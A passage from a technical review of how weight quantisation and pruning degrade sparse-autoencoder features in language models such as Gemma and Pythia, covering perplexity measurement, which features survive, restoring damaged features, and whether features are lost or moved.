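The result partly depends on how Duan measured perplexity. The main test split the text into separate 256-token blocks, so the model started each block with no context. A second test used overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens and scored only the new tokens in each window.

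| Gemma-2-2B | Separate blocks | Change | Overlapping windows | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 458.53 | | 46.39 | |
| 8 bits | 470.56 | +2.62% | 46.78 | +0.82% |
| 7 bits | 432.64 | −5.65% | 43.38 | −6.49% |
| 6 bits | 476.82 | +3.99% | 44.79 | −3.45% |

The model improved on both tests at 7 bits, but at 6 bits it improved on one and got worse on the other. Duan also found the 7-bit improvement in five separate samples of text, and confirmed that the weight and output errors at 7 bits fell between those at 8 and 6 bits. These checks make a faulty rounding step unlikely.

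A more serious problem is that both full-precision figures are far too high. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured a perplexity of 8.73 for the same model on the same dataset. In Duan's better test, the model gave the correct next token, on average, less than a fifth of the probability it gave in theirs. Short context can't be the whole reason, because Duan's 2,048-token windows were as long as theirs.

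One possible cause is a missing marker at the start of the text. Sathyanarayanan and Xu put this marker at the start of every window for Gemma. In the forum thread *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, staff of a public leaderboard said its absence was the most likely reason for unexpectedly low Gemma 2 scores. Whatever the cause, a slight change to the weights might improve a model working this badly without improving one that works properly. Duan suggests that rounding to 7 bits may act as mild regularisation but does not claim to have established this. The same fault could have affected Gemma's survival rates, since the features and the first perplexity test came from the same set-up.

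Even if the improvement in Gemma turns out to be an accident of the evaluation, the Pythia results support the weaker claim that a small change in perplexity can accompany a noticeable change in features. Pythia's perplexity rose at every precision, but at 7 bits it rose by only 2.3% while 13.7% of the features degraded.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu reached a similar conclusion without using features. They rounded the activations of four models to 4 bits, after applying a rotation that spreads out very large values. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings, the setting with higher perplexity also lost more accuracy on factual questions, so perplexity ranks methods well. But at the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy fell by 10% to 23% in relative terms.

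### Which features survive

Duan tried to predict which features survive at 6 bits from four statistics of each feature's behaviour in the original model: how rarely it fires, its mean activation, its peak activation, and the ratio of peak to mean. The prediction scored 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Peak activation was the best single predictor of whether a feature survived. In Gemma, 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. In Pythia, the shares were 13% and 96%. A plausible reason is that rounding adds errors of roughly similar size to every feature's score. An error of 0.5 changes an activation of 1 by 50%, but an activation of 10 by only 5%.

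With the other statistics held constant, rarer features survived more often, but some of the apparent benefit of rarity may be a benefit of strength. Duan's mean activation covers all tokens, including those on which the feature does not fire, so it equals the firing rate multiplied by the average strength when the feature fires. If two features have the same mean, the rarer one is therefore stronger when it fires. For example, a feature that fires on 1% of tokens with strength 1 has a mean of 0.01, as does one that fires on 0.1% of tokens with strength 10.

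A direct comparison by firing rate, without controls, is consistent with this, as frequent features survived less often than rarer ones in both models. Duan cautiously concludes that rarer features are no more fragile than others.

Phrase features that fire strongly, such as the nearly binary ones in the licence chain, should therefore survive rounding well, while those that barely clear their threshold should degrade first. Nobody has tested either prediction. Duan did not record which features respond to phrases, and the 0.1% firing-rate cut-off excludes most that do, including those for rare names.

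Results on factual questions are a reason for caution about such names. Sathyanarayanan and Xu looked at the questions each model had answered correctly at full precision. At the best 4-bit setting, the models lost 43% to 51% of the answers that none of the other three knew. Of the answers that all four knew, three models lost 6% to 9% and the fourth lost 19%. Quantisation therefore affected rare knowledge most, although it did not affect Duan's rarer features most.

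The two results are compatible, because a fact that few models have learned may depend on weak activations in many features, and Duan's results suggest that weak features are more easily lost. Rounding activations may also do different damage from rounding weights. But if a model has stored a rare name only weakly, quantisation could easily remove the name's feature.

### Features after pruning

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Duan compared 6-bit rounding with pruning about 16% to 18% of the weights, starting with the smallest, an amount chosen to give a similar perplexity. In Gemma, 48.7% of the features fell below 0.9 after rounding and 61.4% after pruning. The reported overlap between the two groups is as large as those percentages allow, so pruning also degraded practically every feature that rounding did. This supports the idea that a feature's own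 strength matters more than how the weights change.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, a larger study whose results seem at first more encouraging for rare features, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned three models by up to 60%. They chose which weights to remove either by size alone or with Wanda, which also takes into account how active each weight's input is.

They define "survival" differently. They trained new SAEs on the pruned models and compared feature directions. A feature survived if it and a feature in the new dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

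| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth of features | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, smallest 30% of weights | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, feature survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that rare features rely on specific weights that overlap little with those of other features, so pruning is less likely to disturb them.

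In Borobia and colleagues' control experiment, SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds shared only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features, yet the dictionaries of the original and lightly pruned models shared 50% to 80%. They treat this gap as evidence that they measured a real effect of pruning. But the control suggests another explanation, because a pruned model's dictionary should not resemble the original dictionary more closely than a second dictionary trained on the unpruned model does.

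The most likely reason is that both SAEs in each comparison started from the same seed, which Borobia and colleagues used as their reference. Many features could then match because they began in the same random directions. Rare features receive the fewest updates during training, so they would stay closest to those directions, which alone could make them appear to survive better.

Repeating the comparison with different seeds for the two SAEs would resolve the question. Until then, Duan's comparison by firing rate is the better evidence, because it applies the same SAE to both models. The 1.5 million training tokens are also too few for the SAEs to learn features for rare phrases.

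### Zeroing and restoring features

A degraded feature could still be useful to the model, or it could add so much error that the model would do better without it. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this in a separate experiment, rounding the activation vector at one layer and leaving the weights unchanged. They used SAEs to find the features that the rounding had damaged most, then left these features as they were, set them to zero, or restored their full-precision values.

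Restoring a set S of features amounts to

h′ = ĥ + Σ (f_i(h) − f_i(ĥ)) d_i

where h is the original vector, ĥ is the rounded one, and the sum runs over the features in S. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct in ĥ stays in place, so the SAE's own error does not distort the comparison. The table gives perplexity relative to the rounded model, where values below 1 are an improvement.

| Number of features | Restore most damaged | Restore random | Restore least damaged | Zero most damaged |
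|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| 256 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 2,048 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 2.64 |

Setting the damaged features to zero made the predictions worse every time, so the features were still useful despite the damage. Restoring them to their values from the full-precision model recovered much of the loss. This shows where the damage is, but it is not a practical repair because it depends on the full-precision model.

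The most damaged features were largely the most active ones. The top 1% of features accounted for 5.6% of the damage and 5.7% of the activation. This need not contradict Duan, because a feature that falls from 100 to 90 changes by more than one that falls from 2 to 1, yet can keep an almost perfect correlation. Rare phrase features contribute little to the total activation, so few of them would have been in the restored sets.

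Rounding also biased feature activations in the experiment, which could matter for phrases. At 4 bits, each step is one seventh of the vector's largest entry, so any entry smaller than one fourteenth of the largest becomes zero. Activations fell by 2.3% of their normal scale at 4 bits and 4.0% at 3 bits, while random noise of the same size raised them by 2.2% and 2.4%. At 6 and 8 bits, rounding shifted them by less than 0.1%.

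If information about a phrase's earlier words is spread across many small entries, rounding could remove it and leave only the current word. "Grey lantern clause" would then look like "clause", and the feature for the full phrase would not activate.

### Lost features and moved features

A low correlation in a frozen dictionary may mean that the model has stopped detecting the phrase, or that it still detects the phrase but represents it in a different direction. The frozen template alone cannot be used to distinguish these cases. "Grey lantern clause" scores 6 when the relevant part of the vector lines up with the template. If that part keeps its length but turns by 34 degrees, the score falls to just under 5 and the feature stops activating, although the vector still holds all the information.

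If many features had moved, a new SAE should describe the compressed model much better than the old one. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) made this comparison on Gemma-2-2B after removing half the weights with Wanda. On the residual stream, the old SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. The gap was wider on the MLP output, with 63.1% for the old SAE and 75.0% for the new one.

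The old directions therefore still fit the residual stream well on average. But an average over all features is weak evidence about rare ones, and Gupte and colleagues did not test quantised models. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well even when the model no longer works. When Borobia and colleagues pruned half of Gemma 3 1B with Wanda, its perplexity rose from 64 to about 34,000, yet a frozen SAE still explained 97.6% of the variance, compared with 98.9% before.

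A stronger argument against movement is that simple rounding involves no further training. Fine-tuning can move a feature and train later layers to read it from its new direction, but rounding can't retrain those layers. In Duan's Gemma test, the rounded weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals at 6 bits and 0.98 at 4 bits, so the later layers still read each feature from nearly the same direction as before. If a phrase feature had moved far from that direction, they could make little use of it, even if a researcher could still find it. No Gemma feature fell below 0.5 at 6 or 7 bits, so added interference describes the change there better than loss or movement. The question is more open at 4 bits, where over half of the features fell below 0.5.

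Borobia and colleagues tested whether features that survive pruning matter more to the model. They removed one feature at a time and measured the change in the model's output. The average change was almost the same for the best-matched and worst-matched features (0.695 and 0.696 in Gemma 3). But they compared the altered output with the output of the model without an SAE, so each measurement included the SAE's whole reconstruction error. That error is the same for both groups and could easily hide the effect of a single feature.

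Retraining a dictionary on the quantised model can also be used to look for moved features, but the results can mislead. In a small early experiment on gelu-2l, a two-layer model, new SAEs trained on a 4-bit version seemed to reconstruct its activations well, although more than 80% of their features hardly ever fired. The 4-bit model was so badly damaged that the good reconstruction score meant little. Even if quantisation did little damage, some differences between the old and new dictionaries would come from the random seed alone.

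A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, with a direction for each feature in each model, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. It can underestimate or overestimate how much the models share. According to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), many features that crosscoders assign to only one model represent concepts that both models share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) finds that the standard method overestimates what two models share when their activations differ greatly.

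For a known phrase, a simpler test is to train a linear classifier on the quantised model's vectors to separate "grey lantern clause" from near misses such as "paper lantern clause". If the classifier succeeds where the frozen feature fails, the vectors still contain the information needed to identify the phrase. Restoring the feature's full-precision activation would then show whether the later layers still respond to the old direction. If they do, restoring the feature at "A" in the licence phrase, for example, should make "PARTICULAR" more likely again.
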